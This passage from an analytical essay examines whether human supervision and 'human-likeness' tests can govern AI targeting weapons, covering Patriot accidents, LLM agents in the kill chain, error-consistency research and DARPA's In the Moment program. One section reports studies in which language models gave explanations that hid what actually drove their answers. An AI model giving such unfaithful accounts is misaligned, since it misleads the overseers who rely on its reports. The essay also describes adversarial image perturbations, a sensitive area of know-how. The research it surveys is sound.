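Sharkey blames the Patriot's two attacks on allied aircraft in 2003 on the requirement that crews veto a shot quickly, but the official inquiries give a more complicated explanation. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified one of the aircraft, a Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars. The plane also did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched in self-defense. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still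 on its way from the United States, so they lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that other units had.

The Patriot crew fired the missile themselves, so the accident is evidence against relying on hurried approval as much as against relying on a veto. More time might not have saved the plane, unless the crew could have used it to contact someone who knew more.

A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so the crews had the same problem as the classifier in the town. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an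 automated aid, in an organization that used automatic settings by default.

A supervisor who only watches may be less able to exercise judgment than one who has to fire. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that continuous use of a system builds trust until people hand responsibility to it without noticing and turn their attention elsewhere. They advise designers to assume that any handover of control is total. If a system keeps succeeding, they expect the person to become first a supervisor and finally a "killswitch operator". They base this prediction on earlier accidents and have not measured the effect. The airplane experiments tested advice rather than vetoes, so there is less evidence that a veto fails to supply human judgment, though a supervisor who has stopped paying attention cannot use one.

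Feldman and colleagues also describe a better practice from the Aegis system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares sets of automatic and semi-automatic settings, which the captain can then activate. The crew do most of their thinking in port, as Heller would prefer.

### When the software decides what the operator sees

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents built on large language models weaken supervision further, because they make important decisions before a person is asked to approve anything. The "kill chain" is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. These agents are programs that receive a goal in ordinary language, plan steps toward it, use tools, check the results and try again.

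Suppose a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks probably has a hostage on board and asks it to find out which. The agent chooses which cameras and drones to consult. It may decide that a patch of blue in three of the images matches the hostage's clothes. It may accept a lower level of confidence because it remembers that shade altered a vehicle's color last time. In older systems, engineers decided in advance when the software had to consult a human. An agent can decide this itself, and even if its makers write a rule about when to ask, a language model may have to interpret the rule.

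Initiative and interpretation have therefore moved from people to the machine. Davidovic holds that human judgment counts only if it helps to explain why this target was struck. On a modern battlefield, most of the explanation lies in how the data were selected and combined. If an agent did that, the officer's final approval explains very little about the choice of target. Similarly, if a prosecutor charged an innocent man because the police left his alibi out of the file, we would look at what the police chose to include to understand the mistake, even though she signed the papers. Watching the agent in real time would not help much, because it handles too much information for a person to follow. The supervisor would need another AI system to monitor it, and that system would also have to interpret the information.

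One objection is that commanders have always approved evidence that others filtered for them. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the targeting work, which suggests that little of it reaches the officer who decides. Davidovic can reply that those staff are people, so their judgment is human judgment even if it is not the commander's. This reply seems right, but it means the trouble is that nobody exercised judgment at the stage that mattered most, rather than that the officer was far from the facts.

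The prosecutor comparison also leaves out that a prosecutor can ask for the rest of the file. An officer who could open the original images, and had time to, would be in a better position than Davidovic allows. Minab also complicates the argument. An ordinary gap between two databases kept the decisive fact from the approver there, and an agent that searched both might have found the analyst's note.

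It is unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents. Davidovic uses Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, as an example, but acknowledges that no public evidence shows a language-model agent at its center. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, however, calls for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent that only draws up a list for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon, so the human-likeness standard does not restrict it, however strangely it reasons.

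### Making supervision work

According to Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, the time that operators now have to review targets is "exceedingly small". More time would remedy hurried approval, but armies buy this software to go faster. ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, an Iranian agency's summary of O'Connor's article, cites the ethicist Joseph Chapa on the paradox that checking the output properly means slowing down again.

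Slowing down to review planned strikes would take fewer people than it might seem. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Reviewing each one independently for an hour would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working a single eight-hour shift. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could keep much of that reduction in staff and still limit how many targets each person may approve in a day. Such a limit would do little for missile defense, where operators have only seconds to decide, or for a battery like Ukraine's ALITA, which has two people for 64 interceptors.

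Extra time is useful only if the operator has something to examine. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs encourage people to verify a recommendation independently, while simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust. One easy measure would be to have operators record their own assessment before they see the machine's, as in the airplane experiments. Another is to search for reasons not to strike. Hindustan Times reports that after Minab, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target.

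Such tools may have the same blind spots as the software they check. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals gave several AI models public satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, the most of any model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test does not show what happened in February, and asking a model to mark targets encourages it to find some. Still, a wall had separated the school from the compound for years, and a careful reviewer should have noticed it.

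Some evidence suggests that training helps. The West Point cadets, whose average age was under 23, did better than civilians of the same age, although Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were too quick to trust AI. The nine-country results suggest that the training would have to be substantial. If people with a little knowledge trust AI more than people with none, a one-day course might make operators' judgment worse.

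Armies could also measure whether their supervisors notice mistakes. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray queue to test whether screeners catch them, and a targeting staff could do the same with false targets. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

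Davidovic is more pessimistic. When AI agents do the analysis, Davidovic thinks a final human signature provides little more than the appearance of oversight and distracts from measures that might work, such as better testing and hard software limits that no language model interprets. Favoring those measures brings Davidovic close to the outcome standard.

### What remains of the difference between the cells

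The standard's table forbids an alien machine only when nobody supervises it. Suppose an operator must approve each strike proposed by the classifier that flagged 19 fighters and 49 civilians in the town. If he approves everything, all 49 civilians die. If he rejects one in ten of the wrong proposals, 44 die. If he has separate evidence and judges correctly 95 percent of the time, two or three die. The standard permits all three arrangements, although the first kills the same people as the weapon with no operator, which it forbids.

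An operator who usually just confirms the weapon's choices is still useful, because he may stop it after its first obvious mistake or learn that headquarters has canceled the raid. But requiring his approval can also make the weapon look safer than it is, so officials may demand less thorough tests than they would for an unsupervised one.

Defenders of the standard could repair it by requiring the same kind of evidence about the supervisor as about the machine. Real-time human control would then count only where the supervisor had enough time, a separate source of information, and a record of rejecting bad proposals in tests. Many systems that now count as supervised, including the Phalanx, would fail. A navy that wanted to keep the Phalanx would have to argue that there is little else to hit over open sea, and could no longer rely on the fact that a sailor supervises it.

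## Whether a machine's decisions can be shown to resemble a human's

If supervisors often add little, it matters more that the human-likeness standard makes an exception for machines that decide as a human operator would. An army relying on this exception would need evidence that its machine qualifies. The evidence it needs depends on whether the machine must reach the same verdicts as a person, respond to the same reasons, or follow the same process. Researchers have made the most progress on verdicts, which are the easiest to observe.

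### Counting shared mistakes

A machine may agree with an operator nine times out of ten only because both are usually right. Comparing their mistakes is a better way to learn whether they decide alike. Similarly, if two students both score 90 percent on an exam, we learn little about whether they studied from the same notes until we compare the questions they got wrong.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency:

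> Error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both deciders are right about a case or both are wrong. A score of 1 means they are right and wrong about exactly the same cases, and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance.

Suppose an operator and a machine each judge 1,000 scenes and each get 900 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81 percent of the scenes and both wrong on 1 percent, so they will agree on 82 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 percent, their error consistency is 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 0.11. If they agree on 96 percent, it is 0.14 ÷ 0.18, or 0.78.

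| Scenes on which they agree | Mistakes they share, out of 100 each | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10 | 0 |
| 84% | 20 | 0.11 |
| 96% | 80 | 0.78 |

A commander who knows when his operators make mistakes can anticipate most of the machine's mistakes in the last row but only a fifth of those in the middle row. The agreement percentages for the two rows differ much less.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets the score as the share of answers that one of two equally accurate deciders would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the same overlap. A score of 0.78 is therefore like copying 78 percent of the answers.

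The measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a machine mistakes it for an oven, they count as agreeing. This matters less for software that only sorts people into fighters and civilians, because with two categories, a human and a machine that are both wrong about the same person have made the same mistake.

### From 2020 to the newest models

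In 2020, image classifiers made very different mistakes from people. Geirhos and colleagues compared human volunteers with 16 classifiers trained on the same large collection of photographs. The volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. On 1,280 of these, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.068 against people.

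The classifiers resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The highest score in the study, 0.793, was for two networks with different designs, one about seven times as deep as the other. This weakens the case for a second check in the town, which works only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. A second classifier from a different manufacturer could still flag many of the same civilians.

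Klein and colleagues later rechecked this line of research, which had mostly reported scores without margins of error. The gap between people and machines held up across 52 models, but many of the reported differences between models could have been due to chance. Even with 400 pictures, the uncertainty in a score was about as large as the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend testing each person or model on at least 1,000 pictures.

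The gap has narrowed since 2020. *LAION-C*, a 2025 test using heavily distorted images, found scores between models and people ranging from 0.15 to 0.45. On ordinary scenes, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that the latest models that handle both text and images described even difficult pictures much as people do, while older models did far worse than people on them.

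The newest comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), tested 45 models and ten people on black silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those made mistakes that resembled a person's at least as closely as two people's mistakes resemble each other on average (a score of 0.489). Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The other 30 fell short, typically scoring about 78 percent of the human figure.

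This shows that a machine can be better than people at a visual task and still make recognizably human mistakes, which was an open question in 2020. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because the test used only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend. The black outlines on a white background also look little like real terrain, such as a hillside.

The four models were also large commercial ones that run in data centers. In a related test, models had to pick the odd one out of three photographed objects. None of the seven smaller models tested, which anyone can download, did better than it would have by always choosing the same position. A jammed drone has only its onboard computer, so for now it is more likely to carry something like the smaller models.

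### Why a better machine can score worse

Error consistency is awkward to use for weapons because a machine that makes fewer mistakes than human operators can score low even if they would make all the same mistakes. In the earlier example, operators wrongly fired in ten of every thousand encounters with civilians, and a machine did so in two. Suppose the machine's two mistakes are both among the operators' ten. Its error consistency with them is only 0.33, because it is right about eight civilians whom they shot. If neither mistake is one an operator would make, the score is about zero. At these error rates, every possible score therefore falls in the bottom third of the scale, whether or not the machine's mistakes resemble the operators'.

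Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the highest possible score for behavioral alignment with people at each level of accuracy on a standard set of distorted pictures. The highest possible score at any accuracy was 0.674, for a machine that got 67 percent of the pictures right, slightly fewer than people did. As accuracy approaches 100 percent, the highest possible score falls toward zero.

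Wolff and colleagues think the conflict is more than arithmetical, because a machine that outperforms people is "bound to use features that humans do not use". That seems too strong, since a machine might look for exactly what a good sentry looks for and do better only because it never gets tired. But the claim is probably true of many current systems.

An army would do better to ask what share of the machine's wrong shots a trained operator would also have made. In the example, the share is either all or none, and the commander cares about that difference. Judging this requires many wrong shots, and at two per thousand encounters, collecting a hundred would take 50,000 encounters. Testers therefore have to pick difficult scenes on purpose. Klein and colleagues advise choosing pictures that deciders get right about 75 percent of the time, and no more than 90 percent.

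### Why a classifier can be misled by what people ignore

A classifier learns to recognize tanks without a definition of one. During training, the software adjusts itself until it can separate the pictures labeled "tank" from the rest, using any pattern that works. If every tank in the training pictures stood on mud, the software could learn to detect mud instead. People also learn from examples, but they know that a tank on grass is still a tank.

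A classifier can also rely on patterns that people barely see. The eye blurs fine detail, and early processing in the brain removes more of it, especially at a glance. A classifier receives every pixel. It may learn to associate a faint graininess with one kind of object, then change its classification when dust, a different camera or image compression alters the grain, even though the two pictures look the same to a person.

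Small changes to an image can also add up. A picture 224 pixels on each side, a common size for classifiers, has about 50,000 pixels. Changing one pixel by an amount too small to notice may move the classifier only slightly toward the wrong answer, but 50,000 such changes can be enough if they all push in the same direction. Random noise rarely does this, but an opponent who has studied the classifier can choose changes that do. Researchers have fooled image recognition this way with changes that no human would notice.

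Wolff and colleagues tested the part of this explanation that concerns fine detail. They blurred the pictures before giving them to a strong classifier, without retraining it. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, closing more than half of the gap to the 0.43 measured between people. They then used software to find the filter that would make the classifier's mistakes most like people's, and that filter also removed mainly fine detail. The best amount of blur was close to what the human visual system does to a picture seen for a fifth of a second.

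Making the classifier more human-like lowered its accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, which is the human figure. The pictures were deliberately distorted, so the loss on clear ones might be smaller. Such measurements are rare. If a drone's classifier behaved the same way, an officer who asked for one with familiar mistakes would also get more mistakes.

### Testing for the same reasons

Testers can check whether a machine responds to the same reasons as an operator by changing one detail of a scene at a time, such as the direction of a goatherd's rifle or the shadows on a hillside.

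Pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture are a simple test of this kind. When people choose between the two, they go by shape 96 percent of the time. The classifier that Wolff and colleagues used did so 60 percent of the time, and blurring the pictures raised this to 96 percent. Even then, its mistakes matched people's less well than another person's would. A machine can therefore give the right weight to even the most important feature and still differ from people in ways that a test of that feature will miss, and testers can't vary another feature, such as the shadows, unless they think of it.

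A language model can explain its decision, but the explanation may not describe what produced the decision. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent.

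Developers have replaced those models, and the percentages may be different now, but the underlying problem does not depend on them. A drone's log might record that it fired because the man was aiming at a patrol, when the drone would have fired at anybody standing in that light. Testers can therefore use records of a weapon's reasoning, such as the ones Congress may require, for ideas about what to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

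A soldier, too, may sincerely give a reason for shooting that was not his actual reason, and an investigator can't recreate the situation to find out. With a machine, testers can replay the scene many times with one detail changed. In this respect, a machine's reasons are easier to establish than a person's, if "reasons" means only the facts its decisions depend on. No such test could show that the machine cares about the target's innocence, as Purves and colleagues would require.

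### Why the process is harder to test

Geirhos and colleagues point out that two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. Similar mistakes therefore cannot prove that two deciders use the same method, although deciders that do use the same method must make similar mistakes.

Looking inside the machine does not settle the matter either. CORnet-S, a network in the 2020 study with a design inspired by the brain, came first on one ranking of how well networks predict the activity of real neurons and other features of primate vision. Yet its mistakes were no more human than those of ResNet-50, an ordinary network (0.066 against 0.068), and the two networks' mistakes matched each other closely (0.711). This is a smaller problem for the standard than the difficulty of testing for reasons, since there is little reason to require a human process for its own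 sake.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Testers can measure error consistency only when they know the right answer, such as whether a silhouette shows a bear. They have no such answer when the question is whether destroying a radar justifies risking two civilian lives. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started a program called In the Moment for such decisions. DARPA (2022) said it would measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers in fields with no agreed right answer. The first field was triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first.

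DARPA (2023) divided the work so that some teams measured how people decide, others built the algorithms, and a separate company ran the evaluation. The researchers first put a person through a series of scenarios to find out how much weight they give to certain considerations. The evaluators, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four:

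- whether a patient is to blame for the situation
- whether a patient belongs to the medic's own unit
- the medic's own safety
- whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones

According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the companies that built the algorithms, a language model then rates how strongly each available option reflects each consideration. Simple arithmetic is used to pick the option closest to the person's profile, so the language model never makes the final choice. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), two of the patients are a thief and someone who tried to stop the theft. A system set to give great weight to what people deserve treats the second person first, on the grounds that they have more "moral merit".

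McVay and colleagues tested whether medics trust a system more when it shares their priorities, and report results for 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant saw decisions by a system matched to their own profile, a deliberately mismatched one, and an unadjusted one, and rated their trust in each. Trust rose with similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. Similarity had a much larger effect on delegation. When participants had to hand decisions to either the matched or the unadjusted system, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time, which is also Kitware's stated goal for the program's second phase.

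So people delegate more readily to a machine that decides as they would, at least when the alternative is another machine. The 85 percent figure does not show how many would rather have decided for themselves. British trials of the same program in October 2025 asked whether participants would trust the system enough to delegate to it. Pathfinder International reports that participants did not know at first that an AI had produced the answers. That is a sensible way to separate trust in a style of deciding from trust in machines, but medics who use these systems in the field will know they are relying on AI.

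Willingness to delegate is also poor evidence that the decisions are good. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a medic who treats his own unit first, or makes a man wait because he was to blame, may be breaking the law. A system matched to that medic would copy those priorities, and the medic would probably like it more for doing so. Matching a targeting system to an officer could likewise reproduce his readiness to accept civilian deaths to protect his own soldiers. This is another reason to prefer the version of the standard that refers to an operator who intends to obey the law.

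Nobody appears to have tried the method on targeting. The second phase of In the Moment moved to cybersecurity, though Kitware describes its aim as "human-off-the-loop delegation" in high-stakes fields. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies on autonomous weapons, concluded that no practical method yet existed for imitating the judgments that proportionality requires. In the Moment has since shown that a system can imitate one person's priorities in a narrow set of prepared choices, but a commander weighing an attack does not get a short list of options with the relevant considerations already marked.

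War games come closer to military judgment. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models of the time play the same roles. The models' choices agreed considerably with the experts' at a general level but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The differences depended on the model and on whether it chose directly for the team or first wrote out a discussion among the players. Those discussions were oddly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices.

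The last result matters most here, because a model that imitates people ought to decide differently when the people are different. It may no longer hold, since the models are old and In the Moment has had more success at matching individuals. Still, the game suggests that two deciders can have similar overall strategies but make different individual decisions. A commander would learn little from a weapon's overall strategy about how it will decide about one truck.

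### Which human the machine should match

All these comparisons need a human to compare with, and people differ a great deal. In the silhouette data that Athreya and Malladi used, the ten people's accuracy ranged from 59 to 84 percent, and the error consistency between any two of them ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A machine that copied one of them perfectly would have seemed very different from some of the others. Military experience may not remove such differences when the choice is hard. CSIAC's *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts*, a Defense Department announcement of In the Moment, notes that two seasoned leaders may make different tactical decisions in the same situation.

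Comparing the machine with the average of a group helps somewhat, but it leaves the pass mark unclear. If the machine must agree with the group as closely as the average member does, some members would fail the same test. A fairer pass mark would be the score of the least typical operator whom the army still considers competent. This is lenient, but an army that would send that operator on patrol unsupervised has little reason to reject a machine with the same score as not human enough.

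The comparison also depends on how long the person had to look and think. The people in these picture experiments saw each image for a fifth of a second, so a classifier that makes mistakes like theirs resembles someone who has only glanced. That is closer to Sharkey's hurried observer than to the operator who panned the camera and saw the wolf. The sensible version of the standard refers to a competent operator with time to think, and a match with that operator is harder to measure. Wolff and colleagues explain that people who look for longer make fewer mistakes, and that the remaining ones are mostly random lapses. That may leave too little of a pattern for the machine to match.

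This difficulty points to a better use of the operator who has time to think. The machine should share operators' judgment about the cases they get right, but it does not need to copy their lapses. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured, the vast majority through human error. People had missed signs that civilians were present or had mistaken them for fighters. An army may be able to plan around these familiar mistakes, but it would be strange to build them into a machine.

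If ten trained operators study the same man for as long as they like and four think he is a civilian, their disagreement shows that his status is in doubt, and the law then presumes he is a civilian. The machine should hold fire, even if it would otherwise agree with the other six. This partly answers the question of which human the machine should match, because when operators disagree it should match the most cautious.

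### What a workable test would contain

Such a test seems feasible. An army could collect 1,000 scenes, half of them difficult, from places like those where it meant to use the weapon. At least ten trained operators, rested and with no time limit, would judge each scene separately. At a minute a scene, each would need about 17 hours. The machine would judge the same scenes, and testers would review every case in which it fired. They would count how many of its wrong shots at least one operator had also approved, and how often it fired when the operators disagreed.

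A second set would consist of pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. Some changes, such as a man laying down his rifle or raising his hands, should alter the decision, while different weather, a different camera or a few dabs of paint should not. People who had no part in building the weapon would choose the details, and some of them would play the enemy, looking for changes that led the machine, but not the operators, to a wrong decision.

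How strict the test must be depends on what the weapon can do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a theoretical paper about when to hand decisions to AI, argues that we have to weigh how closely the machine's values match ours, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions are open to it. We could trust a machine with whatever problem it might face only if its values matched ours almost perfectly and we had complete confidence in its beliefs. By the same reasoning, a weapon that can attack only warships needs much less testing for resemblance to a human operator than one that can attack people, because a strange decision from it can do less harm.

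Even a good test would have several weaknesses. The testers must know who really was a fighter. On a test range they know because they hired the actors, but actors do not behave like frightened people in a town under attack. Recordings from real wars capture real behavior, but often nobody found out who the dead were. Because testers would choose half of the scenes for their difficulty, the test would show little about how often the machine went wrong on an ordinary day, so the army would need separate trials for that. The results would also apply only to the version of the software tested. The comparison of 45 models suggests that an update that improved accuracy could make the mistakes less human, and the army would have to run the test again to find out.

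The hardest problem arises when resemblance is used as evidence of how a machine will behave in untested situations, because a machine that resembles people in the test may not resemble them elsewhere. Athreya and Malladi gave 45 models four visual tasks and ranked the models on each by how closely their answers matched the human benchmark. A model's rank on one task was a poor guide to its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. People who sort silhouettes as others do can usually be relied on to see other things in much the same way, but the same cannot be assumed of these models. An army would have to test each kind of scene separately, and it could not test the kinds it had not thought of.
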